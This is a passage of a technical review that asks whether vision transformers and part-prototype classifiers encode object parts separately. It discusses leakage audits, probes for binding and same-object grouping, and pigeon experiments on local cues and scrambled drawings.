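Information leaks from the background in the same way. An earlier study, *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025), used training photographs in which 95% showed waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. On the hardest test group, such as waterbirds on land, late masking with a perfect outline of the bird gave 84.0% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for early masking. Hiding the background after the network had processed it did not remove its influence.

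### Explanations that point to a part

Leakage is a particular problem for classifiers that are supposed to explain their decisions by parts. The best known is ProtoPNet, from *This Looks Like That* (2018). For each class, it learns *prototypes*, vectors that represent typical pieces of the object. To classify a photograph, it compares each prototype with the feature vector at every position and keeps the highest similarity. The class score is a weighted sum of these similarities. The explanation shows the photograph with a box around the best match, next to the training image the prototype came from. Many of the matches look convincing. One prototype's closest matches were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and another's were yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers.

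Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) object in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that the box covers only about 5% of the image, while the feature vector it represents can usually depend on the whole image. Most of these models used CNNs, so the problem isn't limited to models that use attention. However, distant pixels in a CNN's receptive field may have little influence on the feature vector.

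Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured that influence in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They left the pixels inside the box unchanged and used the network's gradients to find small changes outside it that would weaken the match. In a ProtoPNet trained on CUB-200, the prototype's similarity score fell by 23.7% on average, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. These drops are a worst case, because the researchers searched for the most damaging changes. Ordinary variation in the background would probably matter less. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) had already shown in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that specially designed noise, and even JPEG compression artefacts, can make ProtoPNet's explanations misleading.

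The leakage wasn't necessary for accuracy. When Sacha and colleagues hid random rectangles of the training images, the fall in similarity shrank to 5.0% and accuracy on unaltered photographs rose to 78.6%. Carmichael and colleagues built prototype networks with smaller receptive fields. A network whose feature vectors could each depend on 9.7% of the image reached 75.3% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for one whose feature vectors could depend on the whole image. The two networks also differed in design, so the receptive field may not explain the whole gap.

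### The isolation audit

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested how much transformer-based classifiers of this kind depend on leakage. Their *isolation audit* applies to any classifier that divides its decision among regions of the image. In the first half of the audit, they encode each region alone by deleting all patch tokens outside it and running the remaining tokens through the network. The classifier then combines the results as usual. They test the classifier with its trained weights unchanged, and again after retraining the last layers on isolated regions.

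The table shows accuracy on CUB-200, in per cent.

| Method | Original | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 |
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |

Isolation lowered accuracy by 33 points for two of the methods, by 40 and 48 points for another two, and by 82 points for ProtoViT, which fell to near chance. SOP lost only 5 points. It already encodes groups of features separately, so isolation had little leakage to remove.

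The second half of the audit changes the photograph. Let *e*ₙ(*x*) be the evidence that the classifier credits to region *n* in photograph *x*. Let *x*ₙ be the photograph with everything except region *n* removed, and *x*₋ₙ the photograph with only region *n* removed. The two measures are

cross-part conflation = Σₙ |*e*ₙ(*x*ₙ) − *e*ₙ(*x*)| / Σₙ |*e*ₙ(*x*)|

retained evidence = Σₙ |*e*ₙ(*x*₋ₙ)| / Σₙ |*e*ₙ(*x*)|

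Conflation measures how much the evidence for a part changes when the other parts disappear, and retained evidence measures how much of it remains when the part itself disappears. Here is an invented example with two parts.

| | Evidence in whole photograph | Only this part visible | Only this part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Wing | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Conflation is (3 + 2) / 10 = 50%, and retained evidence is (3 + 5) / 10 = 80%. If each part's evidence came only from its own pixels, conflation would be zero.

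Tomczyk and colleagues replaced the removed pixels with the image's mean colour. In the examples they illustrate, existing methods still credited a part with 75% to 95% of its evidence after it had gone, compared with 3% for their own model, IsoPartFormer, which encodes every part separately. These are the averages over 200 test photographs, in per cent:

| Method | Cross-part conflation | Retained evidence |
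|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 49.0 | 83.7 |
| ProtoPFormer | 33.9 | 83.7 |
| ProtoViT | 9.8 | 82.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 42.8 | 66.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 20.7 | 85.6 |
| SOP | 1.7 | 11.6 |
| IsoPartFormer with full attention | 20.4 | 86.0 |
| IsoPartFormer | 0.0 | 5.9 |

The 5.9% that remains in IsoPartFormer must come from the patch of mean colour, because nothing else can reach that part's features. When the part is blurred instead of covered with a plain colour, the figure rises to 18.8%, presumably because a blurred wing still shows the wing's colour.

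Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that the evidence remaining in the existing methods after a part is removed must come from the rest of the image, but it could also come from a constant baseline score. Suppose a method gives every region 5 points, even a blank one, and adds 1 point if the beak matches a prototype. Removing the beak lowers its evidence only from 6 to 5, so it retains 83% without any leakage. ProtoViT's results look rather like this, since removing all the other parts changes its evidence by less than 10%. A useful control would be to subtract the evidence measured for a completely blank photograph.

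The comparison between the two versions of IsoPartFormer is more convincing. Both use the same parts and score them the same way, but the version with full attention retains 86.0% of the evidence, while the isolated version retains 5.9%. Training for classification also seems to increase leakage. The full-attention network's conflation rose from 8.2% before fine-tuning to 20.4% afterwards.

### What the fall in accuracy means

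A transformer trained on whole photographs may do badly on a few isolated tokens because they're unfamiliar. Its final classifier was also trained on features that contain context, and may misclassify features that don't. Without retraining, a fall in accuracy therefore combines the effect of losing leaked information with the effect of unfamiliar input.

Retraining only partly shows whether a method lost points because it depended on leakage or because it hadn't been trained on separate parts. PDiscoFormer regained 29 of its 33 lost points, so most of its loss wasn't due to a lack of information in the separate parts. Zhu and colleagues' method regained about three quarters of its loss, while ProtoPNet, ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT regained less than a third. But those three use a much smaller transformer than the other methods, and the retraining changed only the last layers, so the earlier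 layers still had to process separate parts without having been trained on them. A method that failed to recover may have depended on leakage, or its small network may have been unable to adapt.

The size of the regions also matters. ProtoViT matches its prototypes to small neighbourhoods of tokens, but when Tomczyk and colleagues gave it IsoPartFormer's larger parts, it reached 44.8%. They take this as evidence that the audit didn't cause the collapse. The result also implies that much of the 82-point fall came from isolating very small pieces, from which anyone would find it hard to identify a bird.

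Some of the original methods were also poorly trained on other datasets, which makes their losses in accuracy hard to interpret. On aircraft photographs, PDiscoFormer scored 50.6% originally and 84.7% after isolation and retraining. The higher score without leakage strongly suggests that the model did not need it for this task.

Even with these reservations, the audit and the part-specificity results both indicate that the tokens on a part usually contain much information about the rest of the object. This undermines the common practice of treating the tokens at the beak as the network's representation of the beak. It doesn't prove that the network has no separate beak state. The beak tokens could store the beak's colour along one direction and the legs' colour along another, just as Classifier 3 stores colour and position as separate entries. A probe would then find leg colour in the beak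 tokens even though the direction for beak colour depended only on the beak. An experimenter could check this by changing the colour of the legs in the photograph and seeing whether the value along the supposed beak direction changed too.

Tomczyk and colleagues ran a similar test on IsoPartFormer by replacing one part of a bird with the same part from another species. Across the datasets of similar classes, the altered part pointed to the donor species in 57% to 80% of cases and to the original species in at most 0.5%, while the evidence for the other parts hardly changed. Their model isolates the parts from one another, which guarantees most of that result, but the test would be informative in an ordinary transformer, which doesn't isolate them.

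Leakage also weakens the case that a network relies on local cues. Suppose an explanation highlights the beak, but the evidence in the beak tokens comes partly from the legs and wings. The network is then mixing the beak with other parts, and its decision is less local than the heat map suggests. Tomczyk and colleagues compared the importance each method assigned to a part with the actual effect of removing it. The rank correlation was at most 0.34 for the existing methods and 0.94 for IsoPartFormer, so the existing methods' heat maps were a poor guide to which parts the decision depended on.

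### How much separate parts can do

IsoPartFormer shows how well a classifier can do when information cannot leak between parts. It divides the object into six parts and runs each one through the transformer separately, with positions measured from the part's own centre. It then compares each part with each species' prototype of that part. It also computes a term for each of the 15 pairs of parts from the two parts together. The class score is the exact sum of the 6 single-part terms and the 15 pair terms.

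The researchers added these components one at a time, using a very large version of DINOv2 as the transformer. The last column gives accuracy on the quarter of photographs that were hardest to decide from the separate parts.

| Version | Accuracy on CUB-200 | Ambiguous photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, transformer not fine-tuned | 89.9% | 68.0% |
| Parts isolated | 89.2% | 65.7% |
| Improved division into parts | 89.2% | 65.4% |
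| Pairs of parts added | 90.0% | 68.3% |
| Last layers fine-tuned on isolated parts and pairs | 91.9% | 74.7% |

Isolating the parts lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, even though the transformer had never been trained on isolated parts. Unfamiliar input therefore doesn't have to ruin accuracy, at least when the network is large and the final classifier has been trained on isolated parts. The network reached 89.2% without exchanging information between parts, so the separate parts of a bird contain nearly everything it needs to tell 200 species apart. Earlier work with BagNets had shown something similar using small square patches, but here the pieces are whole parts and each has its own prototype. Pairs of parts helped mainly with the ambiguous photographs. After fine-tuning, isolation again lowered accuracy on CUB-200 by 0.7 points, from 92.6% with full attention, and lowered it by about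 3 points on aircraft and 2 on cars.

Tomczyk and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't require sacrificing accuracy. Across 11 collections, IsoPartFormer averaged 94.3%, compared with 93.7% for the best existing method, which uses leaked information. But IsoPartFormer used a much larger transformer than that method, and averaged 93.0% with one of the same size.

The parts are also not fully separated, despite the zero for conflation. A program that takes the whole object as input draws the boundaries between the parts, so each part's shape may carry information from outside that part. The model also weights each part by its share of the object's area, which depends on the size of the other parts.

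The audit indicates that ordinary transformers mostly don't process parts separately, and high accuracy from separate parts doesn't show that they do. IsoPartFormer has a distinct state for each part because its designers built one in, and a separate program groups the patches into parts before the classifier runs. An ordinary transformer would have to compute that grouping itself.

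## Checking whether patches are grouped into parts or whole objects

*Binding* means encoding which features or patches belong to the same object. The working definition requires binding at the level of parts, so a network must encode that the squares of the wing patch belong together and are distinct from the bird around them. Researchers have mostly studied binding at the level of whole objects. The same methods can be used to study parts, though the results may not apply to them.

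### What a list of features leaves out

Suppose a picture shows a red square and a blue circle. A network that only detects which colours and shapes are present would respond in the same way to a blue square and a red circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure what such a network is missing. They write *O* for the list of objects in a scene and *Z* for the network's activations, and define binding information as

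*I*(*O*; *Z*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*)

*H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about the objects before looking at the activations, and *H*(*O* | *Z*) is the uncertainty afterwards. If the two pictures are equally likely, *H*(*O*) is 1 bit, even when the colours and shapes are known. If a probe always gives one picture a probability of 90%, and that picture is the right one 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The activations must then hold at least 0.53 bits of binding information.

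Huang and colleagues trained probes on vision transformers and found that the patch tokens together held almost all the binding information, but the class token held less than half. A transformer that classifies from its class token can therefore bind features correctly in its patch tokens and lose much of that information before it classifies the image.

They also point out that what counts as an object depends on the level of description. By the same reasoning, a handle is both an object with its own colour and shape and a feature of a mug. Evidence that a network binds features into mugs therefore doesn't show whether it binds them into handles.

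### The same-object probe

A transformer can group patches only through relations between tokens, so Li and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of tokens. The probe takes the tokens *x* and *y* of two patches and returns the probability that both patches lie on the same object:

*p* = σ(*x*ᵀ*Wy* + *b*)

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. *W* is a square table of learned weights, with one weight for each pairing of an entry in *x* with an entry in *y*, and *b* is a constant. The probe is *quadratic* because it multiplies entries of the two tokens together. A linear probe can only add them:

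*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *w* · *y* + *b*)

An example with two identical mugs shows why addition isn't enough. Each token contains a single number, 1 for patches on the left mug and −1 for patches on the right.

| Pair of patches | *x*, *y* | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the left mug | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both on the right mug | −1, −1 | 1 | −2 |
| One on each mug | 1, −1 | −1 | 0 |

The product is 1 for both same-object pairs and −1 for the mixed pair. The sum for the mixed pair is halfway between the sums for the two same-object pairs, so no choice of *w* and *b* can score both same-object pairs above the mixed pair. Attention also multiplies tokens together through queries and keys, so a transformer could compute this kind of relation in a single step.

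Li and colleagues divided each photograph in ADE20K, a collection of scenes with outlined objects, into 1,369 patches. Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so a probe that always outputs "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The last column of the table shows how many of that baseline's errors each probe removes.

| Network | Highest accuracy | Baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|
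| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE ViT-L (trained to fill in hidden patches) | 76.3% | 14% |

A probe could judge fairly well whether two patches belong to the same object just by recognising what each one shows, such as a dog and a chair. Li and colleagues checked this by classifying each patch separately and comparing the two answers, which worked less well than the quadratic probe. In a picture with two identical red cars, the quadratic probe also told the cars apart in the middle layers of DINOv2, but it increasingly treated them as one object near the top of the network.

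### Shuffling the binding signal

To test whether the network uses the signal, Li and colleagues assumed that each token is the sum of a "feature" part and a "binding" part, and used the trained *W* to extract the binding part. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they randomly shuffled the binding parts among patches of the same image. They retrained simple classifiers on the altered tokens to outline each category (semantic segmentation) and each object (instance segmentation), and scored the outlines by average intersection over union.

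| Proportion shuffled | Semantic segmentation | Instance segmentation | DINO training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.0% | 31.4% | 0.659 |
| All | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |

Shuffling reduced the instance segmentation score by a fifth and the semantic segmentation score by a ninth, as one would expect if the binding signal distinguishes individual objects. The DINO training loss also rose, so the signal seems to help with the task the network learned. In the opposite experiment, replacing each patch's binding part with the average for its true object raised the instance segmentation score to 37.0%.

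But the experiment had no control that shuffled an equally large, unrelated part of the tokens. The binding part may also contain information about position or category, which shuffling would scramble too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the clean split into two parts is a simplification and that they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance. They also didn't measure classification, so the results don't show that a classifier needs to bind patches to name the object.

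### How binding falls off with distance

Two patches on the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a single-author preprint, re-examined the same-object signal by measuring how the probe's output changes with the distance *d* between two patches on one object. A falling exponential with a floor fitted the results well:

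*P*(same | *d*) = *a* *e*^(−*d*/λ) + *c*

Here *c* is the floor, *a* sets the height of the curve above it, and λ is the distance over which that height shrinks to 37% of its value. For DINOv3 on COCO, another collection of photographs with outlined objects, λ was about 5.5 patches and *c* about 0.43. The average probability was 0.69 for the closest pairs, which is 0.26 above the floor. If the patches are another 5.5 patches apart, the formula gives

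0.43 + 0.26 × 0.37 ≈ 0.53

Another 5.5 patches reduces this to about 0.47, and 5.5 more reduces it to about 0.44, which matches the average Singal measured for pairs more than 15 patches apart.

The decay also appeared in CLIP and with three kinds of probe. In DINOv3, the drop from near to far pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 depending on the probe. Singal concedes that some decay is unsurprising, because neighbouring patches have similar features. The training pairs probably contribute too. Singal balanced them between "same" and "different" but doesn't describe matching them for distance, so the probe could learn that neighbours usually belong together.

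On ADE20K, accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 or more, mostly because large objects contain more pairs that are far apart. In DINOv3, pairs less than three patches apart had an average probability of 0.74 regardless of object size. The 97.5% is also less impressive because a probe that links all neighbours would get nearly every pair on a tiny object right.

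Singal interprets the floor as a sign of category. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, and matching the pairs for distance hardly changed this gap. A simple measure of token similarity showed a gap of only about 5 or 6 points. The evidence linking the probe's gap to the floor is weaker, because it is only that the two rose and fell roughly together over four layers in each of two models. A floor of 0.43 is also hard to interpret alone, because if distant patches on different objects also received 0.43, the probe would not be distinguishing them from distant patches on the same object.

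### Tests that control for distance and category

Two other studies from 2026 designed their tests to remove some of these shortcuts. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which two dots are placed on a photograph and the question is whether they lie on the same object. The distances between the dots were kept equal for "same" and "different" trials. The researchers trained a small network to answer from a model's last-layer tokens for the two patches containing the dots.

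Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, used a stricter test. For example, they compared two patches on one zebra with two patches on different zebras, separated by the same distance in the same direction. Without this matching, nearness alone gave an AUC of 0.79 on COCO. (AUC is the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, so 0.5 is chance.) They measured how strongly the patches attended to each other, without training a probe, in the attention head that did best on a separate set of images.

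The table sets these results beside those of Li and colleagues.

| Training | All pairs, accuracy | Distance matched, accuracy | Distance, direction and category matched, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | 89.0% | 0.795 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | not tested | 0.779 |
| Supervised | 84.2% | 70.6–72.2% | 0.648 |
| MAE | 76.3% | 80.7% | 0.812 |
| No information | 72.6% | 50% | 0.5 |

MAE comes last in the first column but beats the supervised network in the other two. This is probably because Li and colleagues' pairs often lie on objects of different categories, which a network trained on class labels can tell apart without grouping patches into individual objects. The three studies also used different readouts and network sizes, and Singal's probe found hardly any signal in MAE (an AUC of 0.54). Still, the controlled tests make it unsafe to conclude that MAE lacks binding, and they suggest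 that much of the supervised network's 84.2% score comes from category differences.

Sabri and colleagues also found how some attention heads distinguish individual objects. For each patch, they averaged the positions it attends to, weighted by the strength of attention, and called the result its *attention address*. Patches on one object tend to have nearby addresses. When they pasted two identical zebras into a picture, each copy had its own address, and moving one copy moved its address. This held in layer 10 of 12, although Li and colleagues had found that identical objects merge near the top of DINOv2. Some heads evidently preserve a distinction that is hard to read from the tokens.

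They then edited the query of one patch on person A so that it selected the region that the query of a patch on person B selects. The share of attention on B minus the share on A rose from −0.50 to +0.22. Equally large random edits left it at −0.49; the shuffling experiment lacked this kind of control. Later heads still attended more to person A, so the edit changed where one head reads but not which person the network as a whole assigned the patch to.

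### The handle and the mug

These tests all check whether two patches lie on the same whole object. Singal also used them to study parts. ADE20K outlines some parts as well as the objects they belong to, so Singal could pair a patch on a part, such as a handle, with a patch on its whole, such as a mug. The probe grouped these pairs as often as it grouped two patches within the whole, and far more often than patches on unrelated objects. Singal concludes that the network groups the handle with the mug and does not represent it as a separate object.

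The first half of that conclusion follows from the result, but the second doesn't, because Singal trained the probe on whole-object labels. Those labels mark a handle patch and a body patch from the same mug as "same", so training teaches the probe to ignore any difference between them. Suppose each token contains two numbers. The first is 1 on mug A and −1 on mug B, and the second is 1 on the body of a mug and −1 on its handle.

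| Pair of patches | Product of first numbers | Product of second numbers | Whole-object label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two on the body of mug A | 1 | 1 | Same |
| Body and handle of mug A | 1 | −1 | Same |
| Bodies of mugs A and B | −1 | 1 | Different |

The first product matches the labels perfectly, so a probe trained on them would use it and give the second product a weight of zero. The probe would then give the first two pairs the same score, even though the tokens separate the handle from the body. A network whose tokens had no second number would produce the same scores, so Singal's result is compatible with both kinds of network.

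A network can also group patches into parts and whole objects at the same time. *Modern GLOM* (2026) describes a model built to do this. It gives each pixel of a face a path through five levels, from the smallest part the pixel belongs to up through each larger whole, so the pixel is grouped with the whole face at one level and with only a small part of it at another.

The comparison has two smaller weaknesses. Singal gives no figures for it and doesn't describe matching the pairs for distance. The handle patches may be closer to the mug patches than the mug patches are to each other, which could hide a lower tendency to group them. The grouping rate also counts only yes-or-no answers, so it can miss differences in the probe's scores. For example, a probe with a threshold of 0.5 could group both kinds of pairs at the same rate even if it gave 0.9 to pairs within the mug and 0.7 to pairs that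 cross into the handle.

Such a difference is worth looking for because people show something like it. In Adeli and colleagues' experiment, people took longer to judge that two dots were on the same object when the dots lay on parts with different textures. People still grouped the parts into one object, but the boundary between the parts made grouping harder.

### Other evidence about parts

Sabri and colleagues used photographs of several people to compare two different parts of one person, such as head and torso, with the same two parts on different people. In DINOv2, the attention address separated these cases with an AUC of 0.935, while token similarity reached only 0.651. So patches on a person's head attend to much the same region as patches on that person's torso, although the two parts look different. This agrees with Singal's finding that parts are grouped with their wholes. Like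 that finding, it doesn't show whether the patches of a head also form a group of their own, because every pair joined two different parts. Testing that would require comparing head–head pairs with head–torso pairs.

Transformers group patches partly by whether an outline continues from one patch into the next, a cue that would tend to join a part to its whole. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, trained same-object probes on pictures of two identical blobs, then rotated or rearranged the patches so that the blobs' outlines no longer joined up. The probes became less accurate but stayed far above chance. Certain attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, responded to continuous outlines, and silencing the five most sensitive heads often reduced accuracy more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones. The outline of a mug usually continues into its handle, so this cue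 would group the two. Separating the handle would take some other cue, such as a change in width or texture.

Patch tokens contain information about parts. Tomczyk and colleagues obtained the parts for their isolated classifier by dividing up the tokens of a frozen self-supervised transformer, without any part labels, and then split each part into smaller ones. But their program learned a new projection of the tokens and favoured compact regions of balanced size, so it did some of the grouping itself. *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (2025) suggests why this extra grouping is needed. Tokens from the same part are more alike than tokens from different parts, but tokens from different parts are still very similar, which makes parts much harder to find than whole objects.

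Yang, Neskovic and colleagues (2026) go further in *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers*, arguing that standard vision transformers never group their patches into parts. In their own network, patches exchange information through a small set of register tokens, each of which tends to specialise in one region. They compared these regions with the parts outlined in the PartImageNet dataset. With 12 registers, their network scored an average intersection over union of 41.1%, compared with 25.8% for a standard transformer trained with the same DINO method and 32.6% for DINOv3.

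The comparison is good evidence that the registers make parts easier to extract, but weaker evidence that the standard transformers lack part grouping. Yang and colleagues argue that they lack it because their architecture has no token assigned to a region. But a transformer has no token assigned to an object either, and the same-object experiments still found grouping in the relations between tokens. Part grouping could exist there too, in a form that a method for extracting regions would miss.

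### A probe for parts

A direct test would train the same quadratic probe on pairs of patches from one object, labeled "same" if both patches lie on the same part and "different" if they don't. Whole-object grouping couldn't separate the two labels, because the patches in every pair share an object. None of the binding studies described here trained such a probe, although the Pascal Panoptic Parts dataset has suitable labels. It outlines 194 kinds of part on 16 kinds of object, and *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) uses it for a different test.

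The probe could succeed for several reasons other than part grouping, so the experiment would need these controls:

- **Distance and direction.** Parts are compact, so two patches on one part are usually close together. For every same-part pair, the experimenter should include a different-part pair with the same separation in the same direction.
- **Feature similarity.** Two patches of a striped tail look alike. The probe should clearly beat a simple similarity score between tokens, particularly on parts whose surface varies.
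- **Part type.** A probe could recognise one patch as "wheel" and another as "door" and answer "different". The hardest pairs would therefore come from duplicates, such as the two wheels of a bicycle. A network that only labels wheels would treat patches on both wheels alike, whereas one that represents each wheel separately should tell them apart.
- **Arbitrary regions.** The experimenter could cut each object into random pieces of about the same size and shape as its parts, and train a second probe on those. If it did equally well, the first probe's success would come from position and not from anything particular to parts.

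Small parts would be hard to test in practice. The red-winged bird's wing patch fills only four squares, which gives six same-part pairs, and the squares on its edge include some of the surrounding wing. Larger images would give more squares, and the experimenter could discard any that straddle two parts, as Sabri and colleagues did with those that straddled two objects.

If the probe passed these controls, the tokens would contain information about which patches form a part. The experimenter would still have to check that this information comes from the part's own pixels, because information also passes between parts, and the networks that solve object anagrams depend on this. To test whether the network uses the information, the experimenter could then shuffle it between patches and compare the effect with that of equally large shuffles of something else.

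If the same-part probe failed, the result would be harder to interpret. The probe might have been trained on the wrong layer, or the grouping might exist in an attention head but be barely detectable in the tokens, as it was for the identical zebras. The experimenter should therefore also train a same-object probe on the same layers and photographs. If that probe succeeded on objects as small as the parts while the same-part probe failed, the network would probably be grouping patches into whole objects without separating their parts.

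## Pigeons and bees that solve visual tasks by local cues

Most of the tests so far depend on reading or changing a network's activations. Researchers who study animals seldom have that kind of access, so they usually infer what an animal uses from its choices. They train it to choose one picture over another for food, then show it altered pictures and record which ones it treats like the rewarded picture. They give no food on the test trials, because food would teach the animal which test pictures to choose, and its later choices would no longer show what it had learned in training.

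Animals tested without food may learn that unfamiliar pictures never bring food. When Delius and Delius (2019) repeated some of their tests in *Systematic Analysis of Pigeons’ Discrimination of Pixelated Stimuli*, the pigeons' preferences were on average about 6 percentage points weaker. A weak preference may therefore mean that the picture lacks the cue or that the animal has stopped trying. To limit this problem, experimenters scatter a few unrewarded tests among many rewarded trials.

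### Sign stimuli

Some simple local cues, called *sign stimuli*, trigger an instinctive response. In one classic example, a robin defending its territory attacks a tuft of red feathers but mostly ignores a stuffed young robin whose breast is still brown. In another, a male stickleback attacks a crude model fish with a red underside more than a lifelike one without red. Later experimenters had trouble repeating the stickleback result, and in some tests the males attacked red models no more than plain ones.

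Even if red feathers are enough to make a robin attack, this shows only what triggers the attack. The robin may still see the breast as part of a bird and use other features when it looks for a mate.

### People in photographs

In 1964, Herrnstein and Loveland published the first study of how pigeons categorise objects in photographs. The pigeons got food for pecking only when a photograph contained people. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022) reports that the birds also sorted photographs they had never seen, so they can't just have memorised the training set. Herrnstein and Loveland concluded that an animal "readily forms a broad and complex concept" when a task requires one.

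Pusch and colleagues use the word *concept* more narrowly, for a group of things that don't all share visible features but are grouped for another reason, for instance because they have the same consequences. They call a group based on shared visible features a *perceptual category*. Photographs of people share many visible features, so sorting them requires only a perceptual category.

Pigeons that seem to recognise people in photographs might instead be using the background, because photographs of people may also tend to have similar backgrounds. *Mechanisms of object recognition* (Soto and Wasserman, 2014) reviews two experiments that test this. Edwards and Honig used the same scenes with and without people, so pigeons couldn't use the background to tell the photographs apart. The pigeons learned quickly if the people signalled food, but if the empty scenes did, they learned as slowly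 as pigeons that had to memorise an arbitrary assignment of photographs. Aust and Huber put people who had signalled one outcome on backgrounds that had signalled the opposite one. Pigeons trained to peck at people based their responses on the people, but pigeons trained to peck at scenes without people showed no preference.

So pigeons can learn to respond to something about the people themselves, which could be a whole figure or just a patch of skin colour or the curve of a head. Their slow learning with empty scenes is surprising if they already had a concept of a person, since they should then have learned "no person" almost as easily as "person".

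### Learning a category from shared features

Soto and Wasserman explain these results without assuming that the pigeon represents an object at all. In their model, a photograph activates a set of *elements*, or visual features. Many photographs in a category share some of these elements, while other elements belong to just one photograph. The pigeon learns from prediction errors. In the usual form of this rule, the connection *w* between an active element and the chosen response changes by

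Δ*w* = α(*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is the food received, *V* is the food expected (the sum of the connection strengths from all active elements), and α sets the speed of learning.

Suppose a pigeon sees 20 photographs of cars, each with one element common to all cars and one found nowhere else. After one pass through the photographs, the common element has had 20 chances to strengthen its connection with the "car" response, and each unique element has had one. A new photograph of a car also activates the common element, so the pigeon classifies it correctly. The element isn't specified in the model, and could be a wheel, a shiny surface or a patch of road.

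The formula also predicts that a pigeon learns nothing more once it expects the right amount of food, because *r* − *V* is then zero. To test this, Soto and Wasserman first had pigeons memorise the responses to a set of photographs, with each response assigned to photographs from different categories. They then dropped half of the photographs, so that the remaining assignments followed the categories exactly. These pigeons already knew the correct responses, so they made few errors. As predicted, they later classified new photographs less accurately than pigeons that had learned only the category task.

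The model doesn't explain why, once pigeons learn to give the same response to two categories that look different, anything they then learn about one carries over to the other. This suggests that they have formed a common state for both, which is closer to a concept in Pusch and colleagues' sense. But the state stands for a group of pictures with the same consequences, and it needn't separate any object from its background, let alone a part from its object.

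### Scrambled drawings

If a pigeon recognises an object by separate local features, rearranging the parts shouldn't matter much. In 1980, Cerella trained pigeons to pick out drawings of the cartoon character Charlie Brown, and they still recognised him with the pieces of his body in the wrong places. Cerella later developed this idea into the *particulate feature theory*, which holds that pigeons recognise pictures by their local features and ignore the arrangement.

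Experiments with line drawings produced a different result. In *Effects of Geon Deletion, Scrambling, and Movement on Picture Recognition in Pigeons*, Kirkpatrick-Steger, Wasserman and Biederman (1998) trained four pigeons to tell apart drawings of a watering can, an iron, a desk lamp and a sailboat by pecking one of four keys, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each drawing consisted of four *geons*, simple volumes that Biederman had proposed as the basic parts by which people recognise objects (*Importance of Components*, Avian Visual Cognition).

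Results published by Tufts University cover this experiment and two earlier ones with the same four objects but different pigeons. In all three, the birds identified the original drawings more than 80% of the time by the end of training. They did significantly worse on scrambled versions, but still better than chance.

| Change to the drawing | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| One component moved or deleted | No apparent effect |
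| Three components deleted | Significantly lower, but above 25% |
| Components pulled apart, original layout kept | No different from the original |
| Components rearranged, still touching | Significantly lower |
| Components rearranged and pulled apart | About as low as when still touching |

Pulling the components apart removes the corners where they meet. This made no difference in the original layout, so the drop in performance after scrambling can't come mainly from losing those corners. Avian Visual Cognition concludes that pigeons are sensitive to the arrangement of components, contrary to Cerella's theory. But they evidently don't need the full arrangement, because moving one component had no apparent effect. With four components, three in the right place may be enough to tell a lamp from a sailboat. The result for deleting one component is ambiguous, as it was for covering one of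 two marked wings, because the pigeon may use that component but be able to rely on the others when it is missing.

In another experiment, pigeons had to tell apart four scrambled versions of the same object. As in the object anagrams given to networks, all four pictures contained the same parts, so a bird that only checked which parts were present would score 25%. According to Tufts University, four pigeons averaged 75.9%, close to the 80.5% of birds trained on four intact objects. But a pigeon could have solved the task by watching one place in each picture. If only one version had the spout at the top, the bird could identify that version by the spout's position and ignore the other three parts.

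Training probably explains some of the disagreement with Cerella. Soto and Wasserman describe an experiment in which either the shapes of the parts or their spatial relations were enough to identify the object. The more a pigeon relied on shape, the less it relied on spatial relations. Results also vary with the type of cartoon figure. Vallortigara, Snyder and colleagues (2008), in *Are Animals Autistic Savants?*, report that pigeons attended to global aspects of cartoon people shown against various scenes. With cartoon faces, the eyes and eyebrows strongly influenced the pigeons' responses, and scrambling the faces reduced responses only moderately.

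### Sensitivity to layout without an object

A loss of accuracy after scrambling doesn't show that a pigeon represents the object either. The bird could be matching the whole drawing against a remembered picture, as Classifier 4 did with the red-winged bird, or the scrambled drawing may just look unfamiliar. A list of features can also contain more information about layout than it seems to.

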